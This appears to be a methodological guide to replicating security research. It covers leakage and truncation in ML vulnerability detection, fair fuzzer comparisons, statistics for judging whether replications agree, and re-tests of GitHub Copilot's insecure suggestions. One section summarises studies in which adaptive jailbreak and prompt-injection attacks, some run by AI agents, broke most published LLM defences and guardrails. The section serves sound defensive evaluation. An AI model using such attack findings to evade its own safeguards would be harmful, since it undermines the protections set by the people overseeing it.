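In a more direct test, the replicator shows the detector a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which may differ by a single line, and counts a success only if the detector classifies both correctly. Most shortcuts don't help because the two versions contain nearly the same words. On PrimeVul's pairs, StarCoder2 got 2.3% right and GPT-4, when asked to reason step by step, got 12.9%, compared with 22.7% for random guessing.

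GPT-4 seems to have had a weak ability to spot flaws, though far too weak to be useful. Ding and colleagues conclude that it could not outperform random guessing, but its score was low mainly because it gave both functions in a pair the same answer 79% of the time, which can never count as a success. When it gave different answers, it was right for 73 pairs and had them the wrong way round for 47. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

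### Truncated input

Every language model can process only a limited number of tokens (in code, words, parts of words or symbols) at once, and many programs silently cut off any input beyond that limit. If the flaw is in the part they cut, the model is asked to find a flaw that isn't in its input.

Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection that Evertz and colleagues reviewed used at least one model that could read no more than 512 tokens. Evertz and colleagues also counted the tokens in every function labelled vulnerable in three datasets. The share over 512 tokens was 41.7% in Devign, 51.8% in DiverseVul and 64.9% in PrimeVul. Overall, about half of the functions were over the limit. They report the exact share as 49.3% in one place and 52.8% in another, and pooling their counts gives 50.5%.

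These figures show how often a model would lose part of a function, but the lost part may not contain the flaw. A 600-token function may have its mistake in the first line, which truncation would keep. Evertz and colleagues found at least one real case in which the faulty line fell outside the limit, but they did not measure how much truncation changed the scores.

A replicator can measure the effect of truncation by sorting the test functions by whether their repaired lines fall within the model's input limit or are cut off. A detector that does equally well on both groups is probably relying on a shortcut or memorized answers. The replicator can then repeat the test with a model that accepts longer input.

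Preparing the data can also remove information a detector needs. VulDeePecker, an older detector, cuts code to 50 tokens and replaces numbers with placeholders. Arp and colleagues point out that this can make it impossible to tell whether text fits into a buffer, since both sizes may be missing.

Sometimes the input lacks necessary information even when it isn't truncated. Risse and colleagues found 151 functions that really were vulnerable, and a reader needed information from outside each function to confirm it. Dividing by an argument, for example, is dangerous only if another part of the program can pass in a zero. They also invented contexts that would make 82 of 90 functions labelled safe vulnerable.

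They conclude that judging single functions is the wrong task, which is right if the detector has to be certain. But a detector could learn that some kinds of function are often dangerous, much as a doctor can estimate a patient's risk without knowing everything. Lu and Lagaisse suggest using such estimates to decide what people should inspect first. The claim then has to be about ranking functions by risk, and the experiment has to test that ranking.

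### Prompts

The wording of a prompt can change a language model's score, so a result from one prompt may reflect the wording as much as the model. In the PrimeVul test, GPT-4 got 5.1% of the pairs right when the prompt contained two worked examples and 12.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. A paper that used only the first prompt would have reported less than half the score the model reached with the second.

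Warning signs include a single prompt for every model, no explanation for choosing it, and many answers that the scoring program could not read. Lu and Lagaisse handled unreadable answers well by calculating every score twice, once without them and once counting them as wrong. They also tried three kinds of prompt, and when a prompt contained example functions, they removed the matching pairs from the test.

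Their step-by-step prompt lists things for the model to consider but tells it to return only the final label, and they turned off built-in reasoning in one model, Qwen3. This left the models little room to reason, so the results may understate the models' abilities.

A replicator should write several reasonable prompts, adjust them on data separate from the test set, and report the scores for all of them. Choosing the prompt with the best test-set score would be another form of leakage.

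### How common these errors are

Arp and colleagues looked for ten pitfalls in 30 security papers that used machine learning, published at the four leading conferences over the previous decade. Every paper had at least three. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of them at least partly, and 73% used information in training that would not be available in practice. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems.

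They also asked the papers' authors for their views. The 49 who replied, from only 13 of the papers, all agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and they named 2.77 on average. People who felt unfairly criticised may have been either less or more likely to reply.

Evertz and colleagues checked 72 papers on language models for nine pitfalls. Fifteen researchers did the review, with two judging each paper independently. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the occurrences.

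| Pitfall | Papers clearly affected, at least in part | Papers likely affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data from the internet that an attacker could have poisoned | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Unchecked labels written by a language model | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Data leakage | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Training on text written by language models | at least 10 | – | 0 |
| Spurious correlations | 5 | 17 | 2 |
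| Truncated input | 18 | 6 | 10 |
| Sensitivity to the prompt | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Claims about models that the authors did not test | 33 | 1 | 5 |
| Unclear model version | 62 | 0 | 0 |

Every paper examined had a pitfall, but the most common one, an unclear model version, makes a study hard to repeat without making its result wrong.

Training on text written by language models can cause model collapse, in which each generation of models is worse than the last. Evertz and colleagues tested this with a small code model. They trained it on 50,000 samples of Python code, used it to generate new code, trained the next model on that, and continued for ten generations. They measured the first model's perplexity on each generation's code, which is higher when the code is harder for the model to predict. Average perplexity rose with each generation, and its variation also grew.

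This shows that the code drifted from what the first model had learned, but it doesn't directly show that the code stopped working, because the experiment didn't include running it. Each model also trained only on the previous model's output, while real training usually mixes generated text with human-written text. A replicator who suspects collapse could retrain the model without the generated data and compare the two models.

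### What an audit cannot prove

A pitfall can be present without changing the conclusion. Arp and colleagues tested two programs that identify who wrote a piece of code, using entries to a programming contest. Many contestants pasted the same unused code into all their entries, and the programs had learned to recognise it. When they removed the unused code from the test entries, accuracy fell by 48%. But when they also removed it from the training data and retrained the programs, the two were only 6% and 7% less accurate than at first.

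Some pitfalls are unavoidable because researchers often can't test an attack on real victims and can't inspect a commercial model's training data. Others involve a trade-off. Arp and colleagues warn against removing items with uncertain labels from the test data, because a real detector would have to deal with them. Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged, about 13% of the collection they drew on. Including them could have put some detectors at an unfair disadvantage, but leaving them out probably made the test easier.

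Claims of leakage into language models need particular care. Evertz and colleagues reported leakage in 47 papers, but in 27 of them they called it only "likely". That usually meant the test data had been online before the model's training ended, so the model could have been trained on them. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that leakage occurred.

To test for memorisation, they gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul, and asked them to complete each one. No model reproduced any of the missing halves, even approximately. This makes wholesale memorisation unlikely, but a model can also learn from text that it can't recite.

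A better test is to compare a model's scores on material from before and after its training ended. A drop could still mean that newer flaws are harder to find, so the replicator should use several models whose training ended at different times. Leakage is the likely cause if each model's score drops at the date its own training ended, but if all the scores drop at the same date, the material probably changed.

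The audits also depend on judgement. Evertz and colleagues' reviewers agreed only moderately before discussion, with an average score of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A replicator who finds a pitfall should therefore correct it, rerun the experiment and report how much the result changed.

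## Re-testing claimed improvements in fuzzers and defences

Many security papers claim that a new tool beats an old one or that a defence stops an attack. Even with clean data, the result depends on how well the researchers ran the old tool or how hard they attacked the defence. They usually want the old tool to lose and the defence to hold, so they have less reason to do this work thoroughly, and a replicator should check it most closely.

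### Why two fuzzers can change places

A typical fuzzer starts from a few sample files, called seeds. It changes them at random, feeds them to the program under test, and keeps any changed file that makes the program run code no earlier file had reached. It then changes those files further, so a lucky change in the first hour can affect the rest of the run.

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues surveyed 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. To see whether the problems mattered, they spent more than 50,000 hours of processor time on experiments, mostly comparing AFL, a popular fuzzer, with AFLFast, a more advanced one based on it. The table gives the number of crashing inputs each fuzzer found in two small programs, nm and gif2png.

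| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, then the median of 30 (nm) | AFL about 1,200, AFLFast about 800 | AFL 400, AFLFast about 1,250 |
| 13 hours, then 24 hours (gif2png) | AFL 0, AFLFast nearly 40 | AFL 39, AFLFast 52 |
| An empty seed, then a small set of real ones (nm) | AFLFast more than 1,000 | AFL 23, AFLFast 24 |

In another test on nm, AFL was significantly ahead after 6 hours, but AFLFast had overtaken it after 24 hours. Results also varied by program. AFLFast generally did better on a set of programming tools but had no significant advantage on two image and video programs.

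Counting crashes is also a poor way to count bugs, because thousands of different files can trigger the same bug. AFL tries to remove duplicates by checking which parts of the program each file reached. Klees and colleagues tested this method on one program by applying all of its later bug fixes. Nine fixes eliminated all 57,142 crashes that AFL had counted as unique. AFLFast had found many more "unique" crashes than AFL, but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run.

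None of this refutes the original AFLFast paper. Klees and colleagues weren't trying to reproduce it, and they used a newer version of AFL that had already adopted some of AFLFast's ideas. Their results roughly matched the published ones on the programming tools with an empty seed.

Results from newer fuzzers vary just as much between runs. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) reports 20 runs of AFL++, a successor to AFL, on the same program for 23 hours each. Individual runs found between 1 and 13 distinct bug signatures. A comparison based on one run per fuzzer could therefore show a thirteenfold improvement even if the two fuzzers were identical.

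### Eight fuzzing papers under re-test

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, checked whether researchers had followed the 2018 advice. They found 289 fuzzing papers from seven leading security and software engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023, and read a random 150 of them closely. Of these, 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment, 63% had no statistical test, and half didn't specify the seed files. Eight papers divided computing resources unfairly, four of them by giving the new tool extra preparation time that didn't count towards its total.

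The team then tried to reproduce claims from eight papers. Most of these claims concern coverage, meaning how much of a program's code the fuzzer reached.

| Fuzzer | What the paper reported | What the re-test found |
|---|---|---|
| MemLock | Crashes from exhausted memory, and more "unique" crashes than its rivals | In one program, the crashes needed an artificially low memory limit that the paper didn't mention. Across three programs, AFL found four bugs and MemLock three |
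| SoFi | Vulnerabilities in major browser engines | Code was missing, so nobody could run it. The engines' developers had rejected all seven reports |
| DARWIN | Highest coverage on 15 of 19 programs | Highest coverage on 4 of 18 |
| FuzzJIT | 16% to 33% more coverage than Fuzzilli | 2% to 12% less |
| EcoFuzz | More program paths from fewer tests | Less coverage than its rivals on two of three programs, and about the same as one of them on the third |
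| PolyFuzz | An advantage on programs that mix languages | The modified rival was missing. For one program, PolyFuzz's own seeds reached 814 connections in the code and the rival's seeds only 218 |
| Firm-AFL | An advantage over a slower way of running device software | Partly reproduced, on the 8 of 11 programs that ran both ways |
| FishFuzz | More coverage than AFL++ | On one program, a lead of 8.4% shrank to 1.7% under a neutral measurement |

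Schloegel and colleagues could not fully confirm the claims of any of the eight papers. They chose papers whose evaluations had caught their attention during the survey, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the field. The failures also differ a lot in seriousness. FuzzJIT's advantage reversed, while DARWIN still ranked above its rivals overall, though by less than its paper had reported. The EcoFuzz team replied that they had aimed to find more paths per test, not to cover more code over time. That narrower claim may well be true, but readers could easily have taken it for the broader one.

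Some of the problems came from how the original authors ran the rival tools. In the DARWIN paper, an older fuzzer called MOpt did very badly, possibly because the DARWIN team's adapted version accidentally limited the changes MOpt could make to files. MOpt did much better in the re-test. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that the FuzzJIT paper used an outdated version of Fuzzilli, but they couldn't confirm this because FuzzJIT's authors didn't reply.

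FishFuzz's lead was largely a measurement artefact. The FishFuzz paper measured coverage on a copy of the program with extra checking code, and counted that code as part of the program. Only FishFuzz had been saving files that reached the checking code.

DARWIN also shows why a new fuzzer should be compared with more than a properly run rival. Its new idea was to use an evolutionary method to choose which kinds of change to make to files. Schloegel and colleagues built a version that chose at random and found no significant difference between the two, so DARWIN's remaining lead may come from another part of the program. Comparing a tool with a version that lacks its new idea is the most direct test of that idea, and it usually takes little work.

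Five of the eight papers had earned artifact badges, but evaluators don't usually check whether the authors ran the rival tools fairly.

Authors often try to avoid these arguments by reporting how many new vulnerabilities their fuzzer found, each with a public identifier called a CVE. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs claimed in 35 papers. Developers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, and the rest weren't yet public. A replicator should therefore look up the identifiers before accepting the count.

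### When the replicators make the mistake

Replicators can also treat a tool unfairly, especially when they have to modify it. NEUZZ is a fuzzer that uses a neural network to help generate test files. Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (*Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, 2023) used more than 11 years of processor time to test it and similar tools. They concluded that the original performance claims did not hold and that standard fuzzers almost always did better.

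*When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024) is the NEUZZ team's reply to the replication. It says that the replicators' changes made NEUZZ crash partway through and left it in a slow mode, while its rivals ran in a mode that can be 10 or 20 times faster. It also says that the replicators trained NEUZZ's network on unsuitable data and overlooked one of its two output folders. After correcting these mistakes, She and colleagues ran NEUZZ and AFL five times each on four programs, and NEUZZ covered between 2% and 34% more code than AFL.

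The rebuttal includes the lines of code responsible for the slow mode and the crash, so anyone can check the most serious charges. But its authors have an obvious interest in the outcome, and they call their results preliminary. They also compared NEUZZ only with AFL, so their results support the original claim that NEUZZ beats AFL but don't show that it beats newer standard fuzzers.

The replicators could probably have caught the mistakes by first running their modified NEUZZ on the programs from the original paper. Dongdong She and colleagues, who developed NEUZZ, complain that the replicators didn't do this and never asked them for help.

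A smaller follow-up, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025), re-tested MDPFuzz, a fuzzer that looks for faults in decision-making models. The original paper had reported that measuring coverage helped MDPFuzz find more faults. The follow-up found that a simpler fuzzer without this guidance did better in three of four cases, although each result is a median of only three runs. It also found that MDPFuzz's code didn't match the algorithm in the paper, so poor results from the code don't quite show that the published idea fails.

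*FirmReBugger* (2026) tests nine fuzzers for device software, with ten 24-hour runs on each program. It scores each fuzzer's consistency by taking the share of runs that found a given bug and averaging this over all the known bugs. A fuzzer that finds a bug in three of its ten runs gets 0.3 for that bug, so one lucky run isn't enough for a full score.

### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence requires a strong attacker, and the usual standard is an *adaptive attack*. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define this as an attack built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model.

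Re-running the original attack is a reproduction, and it gives little evidence about whether the defence is secure. The authors probably designed the defence with that attack in mind and wouldn't have published if it had succeeded, whereas a real attacker will try something else.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that defenders have a harder task, because people expect a defence to work against every attack, while an attack paper needs only one success. But an attack that works only in favourable conditions shouldn't count as proof that a defence is useless everywhere.

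The way researchers combine attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose two attacks each fool an image classifier on half of the test images, but on different halves. If a paper reports the attacks separately, the classifier appears to resist attack 50% of the time, although an attacker who can try both will always succeed. Athalye and colleagues recommend using the best attack for each image.

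Researchers learned the need for adaptive attacks from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. By 2020, nearly all papers proposing defences included an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially weakened all of them. Most gave no protection. The team chose the defences for variety, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate across the field, but they reported every defence they had initially selected. They sent their results to the defences' authors, and all but one group, which didn't reply, agreed that the attacks worked.

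Defences for large language models have also done poorly when re-tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In a subset of the tests, an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while a large group of people competing to break the defences collectively succeeded in all of them.

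Good attacks are becoming easier to produce, though. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed better attacks than the existing methods, and argues that every new defence should at least be tested against such agents.

Some defences have survived. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

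*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) re-tested a defence that controls an AI agent's actions from outside the model. Attack success fell from 4.2% to 2.6% when the attacker adapted. This is encouraging, but adapting shouldn't make an attacker less successful, because an adaptive attacker can always reuse the old attack. The drop may be due to chance, since there were only three runs, or the new attack may have been weak.

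When an attack fails, the defence may not be the reason. A language model often refuses harmful requests on its own, and a guardrail, which is a filter in front of the model, blocks others. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of refusal separately for one guardrail. When the guardrail received disguised requests as a real attacker would send them, it accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals. Its share was 0% when the requests arrived in a form it couldn't read, and 99% when the testers gave it the undisguised requests, which no real defender would have. The total number of refusals would not show these differences. To find out what the guardrail adds, a replicator also has to run the same attacks on the model without it.

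### When a stronger attack tests a different claim

Researchers who proposed a defence may object that a stronger attack changes the threat model, so the new study isn't a replication of theirs. A study with a new threat model can still be a replication, but a failure of the defence counts against the original claim only if that claim covered the stronger attacker.

If a paper claims only that a defence stops people who can send a model ordinary requests, an attack that needs the model's internal files doesn't refute it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards with attacks designed around each one, and only two clearly reduced the success of their main attack. They describe this as a harder test than the original papers had set, and "not a correction" of those papers.

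In many other cases, the original claim already covered the stronger attacker. Tramèr and colleagues tested each of their 13 defences under the threat model in its own paper, and all 13 papers had claimed protection even against attackers with full knowledge of the model. Authors who claim this can't then object when an attacker uses that knowledge. A paper also claims more than it has shown if it tests ten known attacks and concludes that the defence "prevents jailbreaks".

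*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) shows both situations. Distillation means training a cheap AI model on the answers of an expensive one. The defence they studied alters the answers to make them poor training material, and the original paper reported that the cheap model lost about 40% of its accuracy as a result. Libon and colleagues first kept the original limits on the attacker and only processed the collected answers on their own computer. This made the cheap model significantly more accurate, so the original paper had overstated the protection even under its own limits on the attacker.

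When they then allowed the attacker twice as many queries, the defence lost nearly all its effect at its three weakest settings. Adding an input feature that some companies offer weakened the defence at its stronger settings too. The original test hadn't allowed either, so these results show the limits of the protection rather than an error in the first measurement.

Still, the original limit of one query per question is hard to justify. The altered answers are wrong more often, so honest customers will sometimes have to ask again. Libon and colleagues argue that an attacker should get at least as many queries as an honest customer would need. At the stronger settings, that many queries were enough to undo most of the damage to the copy.

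Secrecy and computing power are harder to judge. Security researchers traditionally assume that attackers know how a system works, because designs tend to leak. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relies partly on a hidden instruction. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without any explicit knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge, so secrecy helped a little but could not have made the defence effective.

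Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power, and when testing filters they gave their automated attacker the filter's confidence score, which a real service might hide. These assumptions could be unfair to a defence whose designers claimed only that it makes attacks take more resources. But they don't explain away the main result, because the human competitors had less information and still got past the filters.

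If a paper doesn't state its threat model, the replicator should test the defence twice, once against the attacker implied by the original experiment and once against the attacker that a buyer would reasonably worry about. Reporting the results separately lets readers see whether the original number was wrong or the claim was too broad.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

- Run the older tool on its original programs first, and ask its authors to check the setup if the result looks wrong.
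- Give every tool the same seeds, processor time and effort at tuning, and count any preparation time.
- Include the new tool without its new idea, or the system without the defence.
- Use at least ten runs of 24 hours for fuzzers, on a varied set of programs, and measure them all in the same neutral way. Count bugs as well as coverage.
- State what the attacker knows, can access and can spend, then adapt the attack to the defence within those limits.
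- Report how often the defence blocks legitimate use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations leave this out, although a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40% of legitimate actions.

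## Judging whether the new result agrees with the old one

Even after a fair re-test, the new result almost never matches the old one exactly, so the replicator has to decide whether the two agree. Security researchers have no standard rule for this. The SOUPS call for papers, which Mack and colleagues reprint, tells authors to compare their findings with the original ones but doesn't define agreement. Olszewski and colleagues' Tree of Validity has no rule for success either. They call cut-offs such as "within 10%" subjective, since a result can miss the cut-off for many reasons, including the passage of time. Statisticians, by contrast, have many measures to choose from. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* found 50 and concluded that none is best, because they suit different questions.

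### Significant then, not significant now

The traditional rule is that a replication succeeds if it also finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction. An earlier survey cited in the scoping review found that researchers judged success by comparing significance in 44 of 50 psychology replications.

In a hypothetical example, a team gives 200 people a phishing lesson and compares them with 200 who had none. Of the trained people, 20% click on a mock phishing email, against 30% of the others, a benefit of 10 percentage points (p = 0.02). A second team repeats the study with the same numbers of people and gets 22% and 29%, a benefit of 7 points (p = 0.11). The benefits are similar, and both results suggest that the lesson helps. But by the traditional rule the replication failed, because only the first p-value is below 0.05. Nobody has tested whether the two benefits differ.

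Even a perfect replication would often fail to reach significance. If the true benefit is 10 points, a repeat with 200 people per group will be significant only about 64% of the time. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) points out that how often two studies agree in significance depends on the statistical power of both, meaning their chance of detecting a real effect. According to *Bayesian prediction intervals for assessing P-value variability in prospective replication studies*, researchers commonly assume that repeating a study with a small p-value will give a similarly small one, but p-values vary a lot.

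The rule is no better when neither study is significant. Two tiny studies of a useful lesson would probably both find no significant effect, and the rule would count them as agreeing. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) re-examined replications of studies that had found no significant effect. In 73% of cases, the replication found no significant effect either and so counted as a success. When success required evidence that the effect was negligible, the rate stayed below 40%, even with unrealistically generous definitions of "negligible".

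### Four better comparisons

The alternatives use each study's estimated effect and its standard error (SE), which measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. SE₁ is the original study's standard error and SE₂ is the replication's. In the phishing example, both are about 4.3 points.

The simplest alternative is a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects:

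(original effect − new effect) ± 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For the two phishing studies, this gives a difference of 3 ± 12 points, or −9 to 15. The interval includes zero, so the benefit could be the same in both studies, but it could also be as much as 15 points smaller in the second. The studies therefore neither clearly agree nor clearly disagree.

This formula assumes that the true effect is the same in both studies. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (Pawel, Consonni and Held, 2022) uses a model that allows the true effect to differ between studies, for example because the staff are different. In the formula above, this means adding 2τ² under the square root, where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across studies. If τ is 2 points, the ±12 becomes ±13.

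A prediction interval answers the same question in advance. It gives the range in which the replication's result should fall if only chance separates the two studies:

original effect ± 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The replicator estimates SE₂ from the number of people she plans to recruit. With another 200 people per group, the interval runs from −2 to 22 points. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* notes that a result outside the interval differs from the original at the 5% significance level, so this is the same test in another form. The advantage of this form is that she can publish the interval before collecting any data.

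Some replicators check whether the new result falls inside the original study's confidence interval. That interval is too narrow for this purpose. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, simulated pairs of studies of the same size whose results differed only by chance. The original 95% confidence interval contained the second result 83% to 84% of the time, so about one in six good replications would have looked like a failure.

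With both the difference interval and the prediction interval, the more uncertain the original finding is, the harder it is to contradict, a weakness that *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* describes. In the example, a replication in which the lesson made people slightly worse would still fall inside the prediction interval.

The economical answer to this is the "small telescopes" test, which Simonsohn introduced in *Small telescopes* (2015). If an astronomer with a large telescope can't find a planet that somebody reported after using a small one, the planet may still exist, but the first astronomer probably didn't see it. The test takes the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, which is about 1.52 × SE₁, and checks whether the new effect is significantly smaller:

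new effect + 1.645 × SE₂ < 1.52 × SE₁

The right-hand side is 6.5 points. For the second phishing study, the left-hand side is 7 + 7.1 = 14.1, so that study doesn't contradict the first. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, would call such a result uninformative rather than a failure to replicate. If a third team with 500 people per group found a benefit of 1 point, with a standard error of 2.9, the left-hand side would be 5.7. That result would count against the original study, which could hardly have detected a benefit that small. The difference interval for the original and third studies runs from −1 to 19, which includes zero, so it would not have revealed this problem.

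The 33% is only a convention, though, and a lesson that fails the test may still have a small benefit that is worth having.

None of these three methods can show that two results agree. For that the replicator needs an equivalence test. She chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, and accepts agreement only if

|original effect − new effect| + 1.645 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²) < margin

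With a margin of 5 points, the first two phishing studies fail easily, because 3 + 10 = 13. No replication of the original study could pass, however large, because the original's uncertainty alone contributes 1.645 × 4.3, or about 7 points. *Replication of "null results"* says researchers must set the margin independently of the data, ideally before either study, so they shouldn't widen it at this stage. A replicator facing such an imprecise original should probably give up on showing agreement and ask whether the benefit in her own study is large enough to be useful.

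The scoping review describes a "correspondence test", by Steiner and colleagues, that combines the difference and equivalence tests:

| | Equivalence test passed | Equivalence test not passed |
|---|---|---|
| Significant difference | Trivial difference | Different |
| No significant difference | Equivalent | Indeterminate |

It is unclear whether the results of the first two phishing studies agree, as will be the case for many pairs of small studies. Huge datasets, such as those in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, are more likely to reveal trivial differences.

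### Insecure suggestions from GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. In a 2022 study, Pearce and colleagues gave an early version of it unfinished programs in which a careless completion would create a known type of weakness. In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (2023), Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues repeated the Python part of the study with a newer version of Copilot. They scanned most of the suggestions with CodeQL, a program that searches code for flaws, and checked the rest by hand.

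The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. The replication's text gives totals of 550 and 447 suggestions and mentions 28 scenarios, but its results table adds up to 572 and 411 suggestions in 29 scenarios. The table matches the published percentages, so the calculations here use its totals.

If every suggestion were independent, the fall would be 9 points with a 95% interval of about 3 to 15, which looks like a clear improvement. But suggestions for the same scenario resemble each other. If Copilot hashes a password badly once, it will probably do so again when given the same unfinished program, so 20 suggestions for one program provide less information than one suggestion for each of 20 programs. The *design effect* measures how much this clustering inflates the variance (the square of the standard error):

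design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Here m is the number of suggestions per scenario. The correlation is 0 if suggestions for the same scenario are no more alike than any others, and 1 if each scenario's suggestions are either all vulnerable or all safe. With about 17 suggestions per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 16 × 0.3 = 5.8. The interval is then √5.8, or 2.4, times as wide, from about −5 to 23 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, because the counts in the table give 0.31 for the original study and 0.32 for the replication.

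Both studies used the same scenarios, so it is better to compare each scenario's result in one study with its result in the other. Some programs are harder to complete safely than others, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison. The vulnerable share fell in 19 scenarios, rose in 9 and stayed the same in one. The average fall was 19 percentage points, with an interval of about 4 to 33. Scenarios about the same weakness may resemble each other, but averaging within each of the 12 weaknesses first gives nearly the same result, a fall of 19 points with an interval of 3 to 35.

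The paired calculation shows an improvement, but pairing itself had little to do with that result. A scenario's rate in the first study barely predicted its rate in the second (the correlation was 0.05), so pairing removed hardly any variation. The average changed from 9 to 19 because the paired calculation counts every scenario equally. In the pooled figures, a scenario with 32 distinct suggestions counts 32 times as much as a scenario with one, and in the replication the scenarios with many suggestions tended to be the risky ones. Equal weights seem more sensible, since the number of suggestions depended partly on how Majdinasab and colleagues removed duplicates. But choosing the weights after seeing both results also allows a researcher to choose the conclusion.

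The first suggestion, which may be the only one a hurried programmer looks at, was vulnerable in 11 of the 29 scenarios in the original study and in 5 in the replication. Nine scenarios improved and three got worse, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

### Agreement on a number, a ranking or a conclusion

The two Copilot studies can agree or disagree at three levels:

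| What has to match | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Is the vulnerable share the same? | Probably not; it fell by 9 or 19 points, depending on the weights |
| Ranking | Do the same scenarios give the worst code? | No |
| Conclusion | Does Copilot often suggest insecure code? | Yes |

The scenarios rank very differently in the two studies. Of the five worst scenarios in the original study, where 83% to 100% of suggestions were vulnerable, four had no vulnerable suggestions in the replication. The vulnerable share rose from 29% to 61% across the three scenarios about deserialization (turning stored data back into working objects, which is dangerous if an attacker supplied the data). A company that used the original ranking to decide which code to review would have reviewed the wrong code.

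Olszewski and colleagues summarise a scheme by Gundersen (2021) that distinguishes three kinds of reproducibility. A study is "outcome reproducible" if a new attempt gives the same outcome. It is "analysis reproducible" if the outcome differs but the same analysis leads to the same interpretation, and "interpretation reproducible" if the analysis differs too but the interpretation is still the same. The Copilot study fits "analysis reproducible" best.

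The level of agreement that matters depends on the claim. Someone deciding whether a lesson is worth its price needs the numbers to agree. A fuzzing paper usually claims a ranking, and DARWIN still ranked first when it was re-tested, though its lead shrank. Agreement on a conclusion is the easiest to get, especially if the conclusion is vague. Copilot would still "suggest insecure code" if it did so only 2% of the time, so a replicator should say beforehand what rate would count as "often".

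### When the system was updated

A lower rate of insecure code in the 2023 version of Copilot doesn't contradict the result from Pearce and colleagues, who tested a technical preview. GitHub announced in February 2023 that Copilot would block common insecure patterns, and named hard-coded passwords, SQL injection (inserting commands into a database query) and path injection (making a program open the wrong file). An unchanged rate would have been evidence that GitHub's filter didn't work.

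If a system has been updated, the replicator should compare the new result with both the old number and a prediction about the update. If the filter worked, the three named weaknesses should have improved more than the others. They improved by an average of 29 points, compared with 15 for the others.

But CodeQL had also changed. Pearce and colleagues had written special queries for four of the scenarios, three about hard-coded passwords and one about unpacking files, which no longer worked with the new version. Majdinasab and colleagues used other queries, which found nothing in any of the four. Without those scenarios, the named weaknesses improved by 18 points and the others by 15, so there is little sign that the filter did more for its named targets. The average fall across the remaining 25 scenarios is 15 points, with an interval of about 0 to 30. Scanning the original suggestions with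 the newer queries, one of the four runs recommended earlier for changed systems, would show how much of this fall comes from the change in measurement.

### When the effects are on different scales

A conceptual replication may measure a different outcome from the original study, in which case one result can't be subtracted from the other. For example, the original phishing study measured clicks, while a conceptual replication might use a ten-question quiz and find that trained people score 1.2 points higher.

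Researchers often divide a difference in scores by the standard deviation of the scores to put effects on a common scale. If a lesson raises quiz scores by 1.2 points and the standard deviation is 3, the effect is 0.4 standard deviations. In a more uniform group, with a standard deviation of 2, the same gain is 0.6 standard deviations. Standardised effects can therefore differ even when the lesson raises scores by the same number of points, and two equal standardised effects may have very different practical value. An equivalence test on standardised effects makes little sense unless there is good reason to think that the scales correspond.

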